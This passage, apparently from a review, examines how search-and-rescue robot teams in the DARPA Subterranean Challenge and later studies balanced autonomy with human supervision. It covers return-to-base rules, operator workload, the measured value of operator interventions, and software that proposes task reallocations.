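| CSIRO | The robot has been away long enough to need to exchange data | Drives towards the base until data has gone both ways, then takes a new task | During the exchange |
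| MARBLE | The robot meets another robot | Takes account of where the other has been and is going next | When either robot comes into range |
| CoSTAR | The robot's planner judges that its data should go back | Returns to the radio network or meets another robot that can carry the data | When the data arrives, by either route |

CERBERUS's supervisor decided for each robot whether it could leave radio range. A robot with no time budget turned back soon after losing the link, while one with a budget kept exploring until the time was up. In the final, budgets ranged from 5 to 13 minutes, and the return trip could take as long as the trip out. A robot with a 13-minute budget might therefore be gone for 26 minutes, and if it found a mannequin in the first minute, the supervisor might not see the report for another 25.

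Tranzatto and colleagues preferred these short trips to long ones with every robot returning at the end of the run. The supervisor saw the results sooner and could assign new work, although the frequent returns somewhat increased his workload.

Other rules on the ANYmals applied whether or not the supervisor had set a budget. A watchdog program made the robot retrace its path if it had stayed in one place too long. The exploration planner regularly worked out the route home and sent the robot back if it did not have enough endurance for one more stretch of exploring and the return trip. Commands from the supervisor took priority over the other programs' requests, but only if the commands could reach the robot.

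CSIRO's robots alternated between exploring and returning to send their data to the base and collect the rest of the team's. By the final, they bid for these return trips like any other task. A separate rule made each Spot return when its charge became critical, whatever else it was doing. Its battery lasted 40 to 45 minutes in a 60-minute run.

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes how robots from MARBLE, a University of Colorado team, kept exploring on their own when they lost their link and used any radio contact they happened to get. In the team's first system, the robots did not coordinate and covered much of the same ground. In the later one, robots within range of each other shared where they had been and where they planned to go next, to avoid repeating each other's work.

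MARBLE's supervisor could see a robot's state (such as exploring, reporting or going home), destination and planned path only while it was in radio range. He could then redirect it before it went out of range again. He intervened just five times in the final, but that count leaves out any times he wanted to intervene but couldn't reach the robot.

CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used planning software that took more factors into account. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) lists several, including how long a robot had been out of range, how many objects it had found, its battery level and the time left in the mission. The case for returning could therefore be stronger for a robot with many unreported finds than for an equally distant one that had found nothing, a distinction CERBERUS's time budget did not make.

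A CoSTAR robot treated a steady stream of regular signals from the base as proof that it was back in contact. A separate watchdog monitored the mission and the radio links, so that the robot could still deliver its map if the main mission program was in the wrong state. If a robot was too slow, too damaged or too low on battery to return, a faster one could fetch its data. The team's fleet included a small high-speed car for this job.

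### Stopping to drop a relay

A robot could also extend the radio network by dropping a relay. This interrupts exploration and uses up one of a few relays, but it enlarges the area in which robots can consult the supervisor about other decisions. CoSTAR automated the decision to drop one. When its software detected a need for a relay, the robot interrupted its trip to the next unexplored area, and the software chose a spot based on the map, the signal quality, the route the data would take and the estimated capacity of each link. The robot then drove there, dropped the relay and resumed its trip.

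CERBERUS left the decision to drop radio relays to its supervisor, because radio behaves unpredictably underground. Two of its ANYmals carried four relays each into the final, and he dropped three of the eight. Tranzatto and colleagues write that he dropped so few because the robots were reliable enough to send out of range and wait for, and because he was too busy to think about where relays should go. They concluded that more relays would have brought reports in sooner, but only if the robots had dropped them automatically.

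CSIRO, too, had left the decision to its supervisor, because automating it risked blocking a passage. As CERBERUS's experience shows, a decision that needs a person's approval may not be made if that person has more urgent work.

### When a robot comes back

A supervisor does not learn everything as soon as a robot regains its link. In the tunnel circuit, CoSTAR's robots stored all their outgoing data while they were out of range and flooded the network with it when they returned. Before the urban circuit, the team changed its communication software to deliver important messages first and keep traffic within the network's capacity. Agha and colleagues report that the network was more stable in that circuit.

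A returning CERBERUS ANYmal could always send essential data (its status, its maps and the objects it had found), but it sent camera video only if the supervisor had selected it. Each piece of map took about two megabytes, and the base computer added a piece to the shared map only once all of it had arrived. CSIRO's screen showed what percentage of each robot's data was still missing. This is useful to someone about to give an order, because a blank area on the map may be unexplored, or its data may not have arrived yet.

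### Two falls on the same railway track

A return rule can do little for a robot that has fallen, as CSIRO's preliminary runs in September 2021 show. In the first run, which lasted 30 minutes, the supervisor sent Bluey, one of the Spots, into the urban section. Bluey soon lost contact, and within the first ten minutes it fell while crossing railway tracks. The supervisor found out only late in the run, when another robot, Rat, came within radio range of Bluey and passed Bluey's map on to the base.

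The next day he sent in the other Spot, Bingo. It also lost contact quickly, and it slipped on the tracks after about eight minutes. He sent Bear, a tracked robot, after it with a relay, but a moving obstacle had blocked the way. Bear spent the last minutes of the run trying to reach Bingo from the tunnel side but didn't get there in time. The team did not recover Bingo's data during the run.

CSIRO's communication software copied maps and object reports from robot to robot and kept them until they reached the base. A fallen robot's finds could therefore still score if a working robot came close enough to receive them, which happened on only one of the two days. The software sent status messages and driving video only once and did not store them, because they are of little use when old.

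That arrangement earned the team's last point in the final. Bluey had fallen after about 40 minutes, but a rule had preserved its data. The supervisor decided the data was worth fetching and drove Bear towards Bluey, largely by joystick because time was short, dropping relays on the way to keep the link. Bear made contact, Bluey's data came through, and with 25 seconds left CSIRO reported the object that tied it with CERBERUS. One other detection did not reach the base in time.

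### The robot that could not stop going home

CERBERUS's preliminary runs look like a test of whether to let robots leave radio range. On the first day, the team let one of its three ANYmals keep exploring without a link. That robot crossed the tunnel section, caught a foot in a railway track near the urban section and shut down. The team scored seven points. On the second day, the team let none of them leave radio range because it wanted every robot intact for the final. The robots explored less new ground, and the team scored six points.

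A one-point difference is too small to support a conclusion. DARPA had rearranged the course overnight, and the team had also changed its route planning and the thresholds on two detectors. The result might also have been different if the second day's caution had saved a robot that the team needed. In the final, CERBERUS went back to letting robots go out of radio contact.

In the final, DARPA had installed obstacles that closed passages behind or in front of a robot, and these affected two of the team's ANYmals. ANYmal 1 was out of contact in the tunnel section, heading to a new area, when an obstacle blocked its route. It tried for a while to continue. The watchdog then detected that it wasn't moving and made it retrace its path, but the obstacle blocked that too. Only the supervisor could cancel the retracing, but he had no link to the robot and didn't know it was still working. It stayed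 there until the end of the run.

ANYmal 4 ran into the same trouble in the urban section while retracing its path home. It was still in contact, so the supervisor cancelled the retracing and sent it to explore somewhere else. The two cases are unusually similar for a competition, with the same model of robot, the same rule and the same kind of obstacle on the same day. The rule delayed ANYmal 4 but ended the mission of ANYmal 1, which was out of contact. ANYmal 1 was operational for only 31% of its 57 minutes on the course, or about 18 minutes, though it had already sent in eight of the team's 23 scoring objects.

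Robots could also respond to a blocked route without a radio link. When a CSIRO robot repeatedly failed to get through a passage, its software normally removed that connection from the map. If a robot had already driven through the passage, the software kept the connection but heavily penalized it, so the robot preferred any other known route. This was because wrongly deleting the only way home could strand a robot with its data. If the robot knew of no other route and kept failing, it gave up the task and explored, which might reveal another way out. This could take some time, but it needed nobody's permission. MARBLE's planner could also look for a new route when a door closed.

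### Is a rule approval in advance?

Approval means saying yes to a particular proposal, and accepting some of the four teams' rules comes much closer to that than accepting others. The developers wrote the rules and the supervisor knew them when he launched the robots, but that alone does not mean people had approved all these changes in advance.

CERBERUS's time budget comes closest to operator approval. The supervisor decided how long a particular robot could be away, knowing roughly where it was going. Without his approval, the robot would have turned back at the edge of radio range. He could also set the boundaries of the area it explored. Fire services approve work in a similar way when they give a crew an area and a time to be back, and a radio failure would not mean the crew was working without authority.

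By setting the budget, a person approved the robot's absence, but the robot still chose its own tasks while away. Suppose robot A in the damaged office building has five minutes to explore out of contact and detects the voice behind the wall. If the space there is within A's boundaries, A may go in simply because it is the next unexplored place. If the space is outside them, A stays out, however clear the voice is. In neither case has anyone considered whether A should leave the corridor half searched. In the terms used earlier for fire crews, the robot decides and reports later, within limits that a person has approved.

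With MARBLE and CoSTAR, the operator's confirmation covered even more. Under one CoSTAR mission plan from a cave trial, the supervisor had to confirm the start, and the robot then ran five behaviours at once, which together moved it and dropped relays. Counting that confirmation as approval of every later change would make the word "approval" almost meaningless, because switching the robot on would count too.

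A person who approves a change during a mission can usually withdraw the approval when circumstances change, but cannot withdraw approval given in advance while the robot is out of contact. ANYmal 1's watchdog followed a rule that was sensible when the developers wrote it, and the supervisor would probably have agreed to it again that morning. His decision about ANYmal 4 shows that he would not have agreed to it with an obstacle across the path. Approval in advance therefore needs an end condition that the robot can apply without contact, such as a limit on how long it may keep trying.

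The developers and the supervisor also belonged to the same team, and only the score was at stake. At a disaster site, a programmer who sets a time limit or a battery threshold has no authority to decide which spaces a robot may enter. An incident commander could approve such limits, as in the work agreements that TRADR proposed, but would have to understand what the robot might do within them. None of these competitions tested whether someone outside the development team could understand that.

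Asking the operator first does not always give a better result. In the final, CSIRO's supervisor initially steered Bluey away from the railway tracks, but then Bluey lost the link. It climbed to the subway platform, explored it, went down the stairs into the subway tunnel and came out towards the tunnel section. If Bluey had asked to go down those stairs, the supervisor might well have refused. On the way, Bluey passed within range of Bingo, which had found a large cavern and had fallen or was about to fall. About 30 minutes into the run, Bluey brought back part of Bingo's data.

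## Operator overload and the measured value of intervening, 2021–2026

A supervisor who can redirect robots sometimes improves on their choices and sometimes makes things worse, as the volunteers commanding DEFACTO's simulated fire engines did. Records from three Subterranean Challenge teams give a rough idea of what a supervisor's decisions were worth with real robots and how much attention they took. The evidence comes from the competition, field trials modelled on it and two simulator studies. Apart from CoSTAR's launches, the robots did not have to wait for approval, and people intervened when they saw a reason to.

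### CoSTAR's assistant for a busy supervisor

CoSTAR had one supervisor, and everything that needed the supervisor's decision, much of it routine, had to wait for that person. Agha and colleagues write that supervisors were overwhelmed by having to remember tasks when they should have been overseeing the robots and the mission. In the urban circuit, a pit crew member worked through paper checklists and told the operator what to do next. For the final, the rules cut the staging-area team from ten people to five, including the supervisor, and lifting a robot took at least two of them.

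NASA JPL, which led CoSTAR, judged that one operator would struggle to control even two or three robots efficiently in such places, let alone 8 to 15. Other teams had the same problem. Sriganesh and colleagues quote Timothy Chung, who called the human teammate "often the critical performance limiter" in his analysis of the final.

CoSTAR addressed this with Copilot, a program that puts the supervisor's and the robots' work on one schedule. The first version mostly shifted the workload. It kept track of the tasks, but the supervisor still had to start most of them, do parts by hand and confirm the results, and also had to deal with Copilot. Its display put the next four tasks at the top of a long list, which was awkward when a delay forced the supervisor to work out of order.

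*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* describes the rebuilt version that the team used in the final:

1. The supervisor starts the base software and selects the robots. Copilot generates a set of tasks for each robot, with a duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and the tasks that must come first. Four robots need about 60 tasks for setup and deployment.
2. A planner arranges the tasks into a schedule. It recalculates every 1.5 seconds or so, and also when a task runs late or the supervisor changes strategy.
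3. If no schedule fits, Copilot relaxes some deadlines, for example by letting setup run a few minutes into the mission. In critical cases it notifies the supervisor.
4. Copilot checks that the conditions for a task hold, runs the task or prompts a person to do it, and then checks the result.
5. Copilot allows a failed task more time when it retries it. If the task keeps failing, the supervisor can investigate or order another retry.

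Copilot also automatically watched for faults and weak radio links and created tasks to deal with them. According to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), Copilot took over planning and scheduling, but carried out tasks itself only where safety was not at stake. A person still pressed each robot's power button and approved certain steps, including each launch. The supervisor also assessed the objects that robots reported and could send any robot to a new place as a high priority.

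Most of these tasks came from a fixed list. Copilot scheduled them, while the robots' exploration software chose which passage to search. Copilot is therefore evidence about relieving an overloaded supervisor, and only indirect evidence about how a supervisor would respond to a proposal to move a robot from one search to another.

The clearest improvement was in launching robots. In the urban circuit, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average to enter the course. In the first preliminary run of the final event, CoSTAR launched six ground robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In the second preliminary run and the prize run, the first three robots met the team's target of one a minute.

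The team also redesigned the screen for reviewing objects, aiming to cut the review time per report from about 90 seconds to 15. CoSTAR used the time saved to lower its detection threshold, so that the supervisor could check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. That may well have been worthwhile, but it left the supervisor just as busy with reviewing as before.

These results come from screen recordings, software logs and mouse positions. CoSTAR did not measure the supervisor's workload, leaving that for future research. The team had also replaced most of its interface since the urban circuit and had another year and a half to practise, so the faster launches can't be attributed to Copilot alone. Even with Copilot, the team chose to run at most six robots, partly to limit the load on the radio network, although it had run 11 in tests.

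### Five interventions by MARBLE's supervisor

MARBLE tried to prevent overload by giving its supervisor robots that seldom needed his help. Biggie and colleagues report that in the prize run he took over a robot five times after launch, each time by driving it directly.

| Start (min:s) | Robot | Time spent driving | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | First Spot | 4 min | Enter a narrow cave passage | Two objects |
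| 21:54 | Second Spot | 9 min 58 s | Get through fog in the tunnel section | Six objects |
| 35:04 | Wheeled robot | 24 s | Keep away from the course exit | No points |
| 39:24 | First Spot | 3 min 20 s | Go down a staircase | Failed because the link kept dropping |
| 49:40 | Other wheeled robot | 21 s | Keep away from the course exit | No points |

One table in the paper swaps the points for the first two, but the text gives the fog intervention six points in three places.

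The supervisor intervened only five times in an hour, but spent 18 minutes, or 30% of the mission, driving one robot or another. The cave and the fog took 14 of those minutes.

Neither Spot would likely have entered those places on its own. In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman attribute both cases to safety settings the team had chosen before the run. In the cave, the planner used a robot width that required more clearance than the passage offered, so it never plotted a route through. In the fog, it could plot a route but calculated that the robot would map too little new space to justify the trip.

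The supervisor knew that narrow cave passages often open into wider spaces, and this one was near the start of its section, so there was probably more beyond it. By the time he turned to the fog, the team's map had almost stopped growing. Losing one robot there would not have ended the mission, and he saw no better use for it.

Together the two decisions led to eight of MARBLE's 18 points. The net gain may have been smaller, because the robots might have scored other points in that time. Biggie and Heckman judged that the second Spot had little left to explore outside the fog. But Biggie and colleagues show a robot planning a route to an unexplored part of the urban section just before the supervisor took over, and this appears to be the same robot at the same moment.

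Biggie and Heckman also ran the course in a simulator without human supervision. The simulated robots explored about as much of the urban section as the real ones had, but much less of the tunnel and cave sections. This fits their account, although simulated and real runs can differ for reasons other than supervision.

Driving one robot left the supervisor with less attention for the others. MARBLE's robots passed six objects that the team never reported. Information about three of them reached the supervisor, but he missed it because he had too much else to do. The second Spot slipped on a rock and fell 22 seconds after he began trying to steer the first one down the stairs, though he might not have been able to prevent the fall anyway.

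He also earned seven points by watching. He spotted five objects in the robots' video that their software had missed and corrected the positions of two more. These points probably overlap with the eight that followed his driving, but they suggest that a supervisor with time to watch the video can contribute about as much as one who is driving a robot.

Biggie and Heckman recommended automating the judgement behind the two critical interventions. They said the mission-management software should be able to override the planner's safety settings when the likely gain justifies the risk, using information such as "this is fog" or "this is a cave". They doubted that anyone could write rules for every combination of circumstances, and suggested combining learned exploration methods with conventional planners.

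A simpler change, letting the robot request permission to accept a tighter clearance, might have saved much of the 14 minutes, because the supervisor could have approved the request and gone back to his other work. The same change might have helped in the fog, but the two papers disagree about how the robot performed there. One reports that its mapping and navigation held up well, while Biggie and colleagues write that it could not plan a path through the fog at all.

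### Sixteen missions with and without direction

One prize run can't show what would have happened without the supervisor. CSIRO's researchers came closer to an answer by running the same course twice. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 missions with real robots that totalled ten hours.

The first four runs the researchers analysed afterwards were hour-long runs from the team's own cave trial. Operators drove robots directly for less than nine minutes of the four hours. The robots found 14 of the 44 objects, and the operators found two more by inspecting the map. The operators intervened so little that the researchers wondered how much the operator was adding.

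They then ran 12 half-hour missions over three days at an outdoor site in Brisbane. Each mission had 16 hidden objects and three robots, except for one pair that used four robots. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, took turns. An operator first ran a course with full freedom to set priorities, place waypoints or drive. The same operator then sent the robots round the same course without being allowed to direct them, and only confirmed the objects they reported. Safety observers followed every robot with an emergency stop.

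| Missions | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total (of 96) | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects the operator confirmed just after time ran out in mission 8.

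Seven of the 11 extra objects came from a single pair of missions. The researchers had added an obstacle to that course that left a narrow gap, and the robots couldn't get past it on their own. One robot also caught some temporary fencing, and its safety observer stopped it. In the earlier mission, the operator had got robots past the gap. He admitted afterwards that he had been in a worse mood than the day before and had felt more inclined to intervene, which probably helped on this course.

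The other five pairs were close. In the last one, both teams found everything, and the robots alone finished about four minutes sooner. Three of the six pairs were tied, and the directed team won the other three. That would happen one time in eight if direction made no difference, so six pairs are too few to establish how large the average benefit is. In these pairs, the operator helped a lot when the robots met something they couldn't handle, and not much otherwise.

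The directed robots also covered more ground, 17,714 square metres against 15,937. Observers stopped robots for safety reasons twice in the directed missions and three times in the others, too few stops to compare.

Operators got this benefit while driving the robots for only about two minutes per mission on average. For 70% of the time, the robots followed priorities or tasks the operator had set and worked out the details themselves. MARBLE's supervisor drove for 18 minutes, though that mission was twice as long.

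Directed teams found their first object after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, 38 seconds sooner than the robots alone. But when directing the robots, operators took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't directing, and then another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds.

In the first mission of the first pair, with the operator directing, a robot took 43 seconds to detect a mannequin representing a survivor. The operator opened the report almost 11 minutes into the mission and submitted it at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In the second mission, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the same mannequin, about three and a half minutes longer, but the operator submitted the report at 7 minutes 44 seconds, about six minutes earlier.

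The averages probably exaggerate this effect. The missions without direction always came second, when the operator had already seen the objects on that course. Operators also had less to do in those missions because the rules did not let them correct a wrong label or position. In addition, Robinson and colleagues had not asked anyone to answer quickly. Still, the operators described the same conflict. One said that once you pick up the joystick, "you can't do anything else". Both rated the directed missions as significantly more demanding.

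Watching the robots work alone made the operators trust them more and expect to intervene less, even though they often couldn't tell why a robot had chosen a particular route. One operator recommended that new operators watch such a run before taking charge. Robinson and colleagues still concluded that teams with an operator were better for search and rescue, but suggested giving each operator fewer robots, or less directing to do, so that they could respond faster.

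### Novices step in too early

CSIRO's two operators were highly experienced, but a firefighter with a new robot would not be, so it matters whether the value of intervening depends on expertise. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator that CSIRO had built for its robots.

The researchers recruited 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five with substantial experience. All of them watched the same recordings of one robot exploring four tunnel courses, each designed to get the robot into difficulty eventually. Participants could intervene once per course by placing a waypoint. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

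Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall, whereas people with more experience gave it time to recover on its own. The experts also placed their waypoints more consistently and directed the robot away from trouble. On one course, novices and the middle group sent it into a narrow tunnel where it would get stuck.

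The robot explored significantly more after experts or the middle group intervened than when nobody did, but not after novices intervened. On one of the four courses, it did better alone than with help. The robot wasn't stuck on that course, but late in the run it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one, and only a few participants noticed.

Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for the middle group, although only 19 people answered. An organization therefore can't use people's confidence to decide who should have the power to override a robot.

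Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice that it needed some. The preference looked stronger among novices, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Requests would at least address participants' habit of stepping in too soon, provided the robot could detect that it had a problem. On the course with the wrong turn, it would not have detected one and so would not have asked for help.

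Data from five experts can suggest a pattern but are not enough to estimate its size. The statistical tests also seem to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The single waypoint is a bigger limitation for anyone designing a real system, because a novice who intervenes too early at a disaster site can usually try again and might learn to wait.

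### Adding people

Explorer used human aides, rather than software like Copilot, to remind its operator about tasks. An aide needs no programming and may notice a problem that isn't on any list. But the operator still has to do the task after a reminder, whereas Copilot could do some tasks itself. Sriganesh and colleagues report no measurements of how much the aides helped, and Explorer's fourth place, one above CoSTAR, doesn't show which method was better.

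The contest allowed each team only one supervisor, so teams couldn't divide the decisions among several people. The system that Sriganesh and colleagues built afterwards allows several operators, so two people could give the same robot conflicting orders. To prevent this, each robot takes orders from only one operator's station at a time. Another operator can request control but can't take it while the first holds a lock on the robot. This keeps authority clear, but it could leave a robot on an unimportant task while the person holding the lock is busy elsewhere.

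Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, studied how two operators work together. Eight pairs of students carried out a mission in a simulated nuclear power plant. One student in each pair flew a drone that could detect radiation, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They needed both robots to find a radiation source, shut it off at a valve, then find a dummy and bring it to safety.

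Each pair worked under three arrangements in random order. With a shared display, both people saw both robots' cameras and the plant's security cameras. With separate displays, each saw only their own robot's view and had to ask about the rest.

| Average result | Same room, shared display | Different rooms, shared display | Same room, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
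| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay in handing over between operators | 6.6 s | 11.8 s | 17.3 s |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 38 | 58 | 42 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

Without a shared display, people lost track of what their partner was doing and took longest to hand over, but they didn't find the work significantly harder. Moving them to different rooms raised their workload sharply, even though they could still see the same pictures. Heart rate and skin measurements were consistent with this.

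Only eight pairs took part, but each tried every arrangement, and the differences were large and fairly consistent, so the ranking of the arrangements is probably right for similar people doing a similar task. The participants were students, most of whom had used robots before, rather than rescuers in the middle of a 12-hour shift, and the missions lasted about five or six minutes.

Kenan and colleagues didn't test one person controlling both robots, so their study can't show whether a second operator is worth having, or how the pair would compare with one operator and an assistant like Copilot. It is more useful for deciding where to put the people a team already has. Their results fit what happened at Mirandola, where the drone's specialist went to stand beside the pilot. Whoever approves moving a task between two operators' robots would probably do better in the same room as both operators,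 looking at the same display.

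## Systems that propose a reallocation and wait for an answer, 2022–2026

Most people who watched CSIRO's simulated robot get into difficulty wanted it to ask for help rather than leave them to notice the problem. To ask for help on behalf of a whole team, software has to detect that the plan is failing, work out a better one and show it to the supervisor. Between 2022 and 2026, several research groups built parts of such a system and tested them in simulation or with study participants, but not at a real disaster.

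The systems differ in how much they leave to the operator. Software from the University of Southern California suggests a change, and the supervisor decides. In a French bidding method, the robots divide the tasks among themselves without waiting for anyone, but an operator can alter the bids. HECTOR, a planner for large fleets, takes orders from an operator and waits for an answer only when the orders conflict.

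### Suggestions for a plan that is going wrong

The Californian work first considered the supervisor of a robot team after an earthquake, flood or wildfire. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (2019) describes a mission in which people at a base station give each robot a list of instructions and send it out to explore and collect data. Some robots then go out of radio range, and the supervisor can change their tasks by sending another robot with new instructions. A change therefore has to wait for both the supervisor's decision and its delivery, and supervisors are under constant pressure to decide quickly.

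A contingency is an event that may disrupt the plan. In these missions, the usual causes are robot failures, intermittent radio links, and late or incomplete information. The supervisor often can't tell which has happened. A robot silent for ten minutes may have broken down or may be working normally behind a concrete wall.

In *Generating Task Reallocation Suggestions to Handle Contingencies in Human-Supervised Multi-Robot Missions*, Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta (2024) address how to suggest who should do what once the plan is in trouble. In a related paper, *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance*, Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues (2024) outline how their software produces a suggestion. The software first uses heuristics to select tasks worth reassigning, then simulates the mission forward from the present to estimate how likely each outcome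 is.

The rules of thumb are necessary because there are so many possible allocations. Five robots can share eight tasks in 390,625 ways, even ignoring the order of the tasks, and the software would have to simulate each allocation many times because the cause of a robot's silence is unknown. If a silent robot comes back by itself in 70 of 100 simulated runs, sending a second robot to take over its task is a wasted trip in those 70 and may rescue the task in the other 30. Whether to send the second robot then depends on how urgent the task is and what else that robot could be doing.

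The supervisor receives an alert with an assessment of the risk and a suggested task change. The design of a decision aid can strongly affect how well people use it, so Al-Hussaini and Guan's group ran preliminary user studies to settle the design and then a larger study to test it. With the alerts, supervisors made better and faster decisions and achieved more in the mission, and they needed little training.

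People who trusted automation more also performed better when they got alerts. This makes sense if the suggestions were mostly good, since people who trust them spend less time doubting them. With poor suggestions the same people might well do worse, as the headquarters players in the ORCHID trials did when they confirmed plans without discussing them. People who scored high on agreeableness and conscientiousness were among those who benefited most, but these scores would be a poor way to choose a rescue team's supervisor, because a study that examines several personality traits can easily find a link by chance.

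### A suggestion that gets worse while it waits

Rosenfeld (2017) criticized work on robot teams for implicitly assuming that robots rarely need help and that the operator has a single task at any moment. Supervisors usually have more than one task, so a suggestion may go unanswered for minutes while the robots keep moving.

In an invented example, robot C breaks down in the damaged office building with eight rooms left to search. Everyone has to stop work in 12 minutes, and each room takes one minute. The software offers the supervisor two replacements:

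- Robot A is two minutes away. It is driving in the other direction to film a corridor, so every minute of waiting adds a minute to its trip back. It reaches the rooms in 90 of 100 simulated runs.
- Robot B is parked at the entrance, five minutes away. Its route is rougher, and it gets through in 80 of 100 runs.

Neither robot has other urgent work. If the supervisor answers after *d* minutes, A reaches the rooms at *d* + (2 + *d*) minutes and B at *d* + 5. The expected number of rooms searched in the remaining time is

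A: 0.9 × (10 − 2*d*), but never more than 0.9 × 8

B: 0.8 × (7 − *d*)

| The supervisor answers after | Send A | Send B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.2 rooms | 4.8 rooms |
| 3 minutes | 3.6 rooms | 3.2 rooms |
| 5 minutes | 0 rooms | 1.6 rooms |

A is the better choice for the first 3 minutes and 24 seconds after the breakdown, and B is better from then on. If the software doesn't update its ranking, a supervisor who returns after five minutes and approves the top suggestion sends A on a trip that achieves nothing.

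The software could keep recalculating the two scores and swap the suggestions when B moves ahead. It would have to show the swap clearly, or the supervisor might approve B when they meant to approve A. It could also display how long each suggestion will stay valid.

If the software has to rank the suggestions only once, for example because the supervisor has a slow connection, it can account for how quickly the supervisor usually answers. Suppose the supervisor answers after one minute in 40% of cases and after five minutes in the rest. Both suggestions then average about 2.9 rooms. If the supervisor answers after one minute less often than that, the software should rank B first, although A would be better if the answer came immediately.

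The simplest solution in this case is for A to stop as soon as the software makes the suggestion. A would then still be two minutes away when the answer came, and even after a five-minute wait, the expected number of rooms searched would be 4.5. A would lose a few minutes of filming. Stopping would be a bad rule for a robot whose present task is urgent, or for a drone that uses up its battery while hovering.

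### Reasons that a supervisor can check

A supervisor who sees only a proposal such as "send A" has to trust the software or repeat its work. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a method that explains a robot team's plan in ordinary language and tested it in user studies with operators. It uses contrastive explanations, which give the reasons the software chose one plan instead of another.

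The method selects relevant information from task allocation (which robot does what), scheduling (when) and motion planning (by what route). For the two replacements above, the supervisor would need to know that A is closer (from the robots' positions), that its advantage shrinks with every minute (from the schedule) and that B's route is rough (from the route planner). An explanation based on distance alone would make A look like the right choice at any time.

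Schneider and colleagues want explanations to justify valid plans and to help users find and correct errors in invalid ones. The second purpose matters more for approval, because explanations that only make plans sound reasonable will also make people more likely to accept bad ones. But an explanation can't include facts that the software doesn't have. If a firefighter has just seen the ceiling over C's rooms sag, the plan will be dangerous even though the explanation of A's advantages is accurate.

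### Bidding in a robot's name

*Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) deals with knowledge that the operator has but the robots' bids leave out. In its example, a search and rescue mission after an earthquake, three robots bid to carry medical supplies to survivors. Ground robot A bids 10, drone B bids 6 and drone C bids 8, so A wins. But the operator knows that aftershocks have made the building unstable, so a heavy robot could do harm, and that a power line the robots' sensors missed is lying across A's route.

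Guillet and colleagues let the operator place a bid on a robot's behalf instead of directing the robots by hand. They call this bid intercession. Each bid has a priority level, 0 if a robot places it and 1 if the operator does, so the operator's bid replaces the robot's own.

| | Robots' own bids | Operator bids 11 for B | Operator multiplies both drones' bids by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ground robot | 10 | 10 | 10 |
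| B, drone | 6 | 11 | 60 |
| C, drone | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Winner | A | B | C |

The operator picks the robot in the first kind of bid, but in the second the operator decides only that a drone should go, and the drones select which one. The second kind takes less thought from the operator and uses the drones' own position data.

The method extends CBBA, an established auction without an auctioneer. CSIRO's robots in the Subterranean Challenge bid in a similar way. Guillet and colleagues call their version I-CBBA, and it works as follows:

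1. Each robot calculates its own bid for every available task, based on how much the task would add to its plan.
2. The robot compares this bid with any that somebody else has placed in its name, and keeps the one with the higher priority.
3. It looks for tasks where the bid it kept beats the best bid it knows of from the rest of the team. It adds the one with the highest bid to its plan, and repeats the process until there are no more such tasks.
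4. Robots within radio range exchange their lists of winning bids and winners. They also exchange all the bids they know of for every robot and task, along with the priorities.
5. A robot drops a task if another robot has outbid it, or if a bid of higher priority has replaced the one it was using. It also drops every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would do the dropped one. Then it starts again.

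The rule in the second step can be written exactly. If a robot has stored a bid *v* with priority *p*, and another bid *w* for the same robot and task arrives with priority *q*, it keeps

*w* if *q* > *p* and *w* is not zero

*v* if *q* < *p*

and uses a fixed tie-breaking rule if *q* = *p*.

The operator has to reach only one robot, which passes the bid on to the others. The system can also use more than two priority levels. An incident commander's bids could outrank an operator's, which would give the robots a simple version of the chain of command.

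CBBA guarantees that the robots will agree on a single allocation in which no task is assigned to two robots. Guillet and colleagues argue that I-CBBA keeps this guarantee because the operator's bids change only the scores, not the procedure for reaching agreement. If the operator's bids are poor, the robots will agree just as reliably on a poor allocation.

The rule also gives operators no way to forbid a task through bidding. An operator's bid of zero doesn't replace the robot's own bid, and a robot with a very small bid still wins if no other robot can do the task. To keep robots out of a space where rescuers are working, a team would need a separate prohibition. An operator's bid could also win a robot a task it can't perform, because it would outrank the zero that the robot bids when it lacks the necessary equipment.

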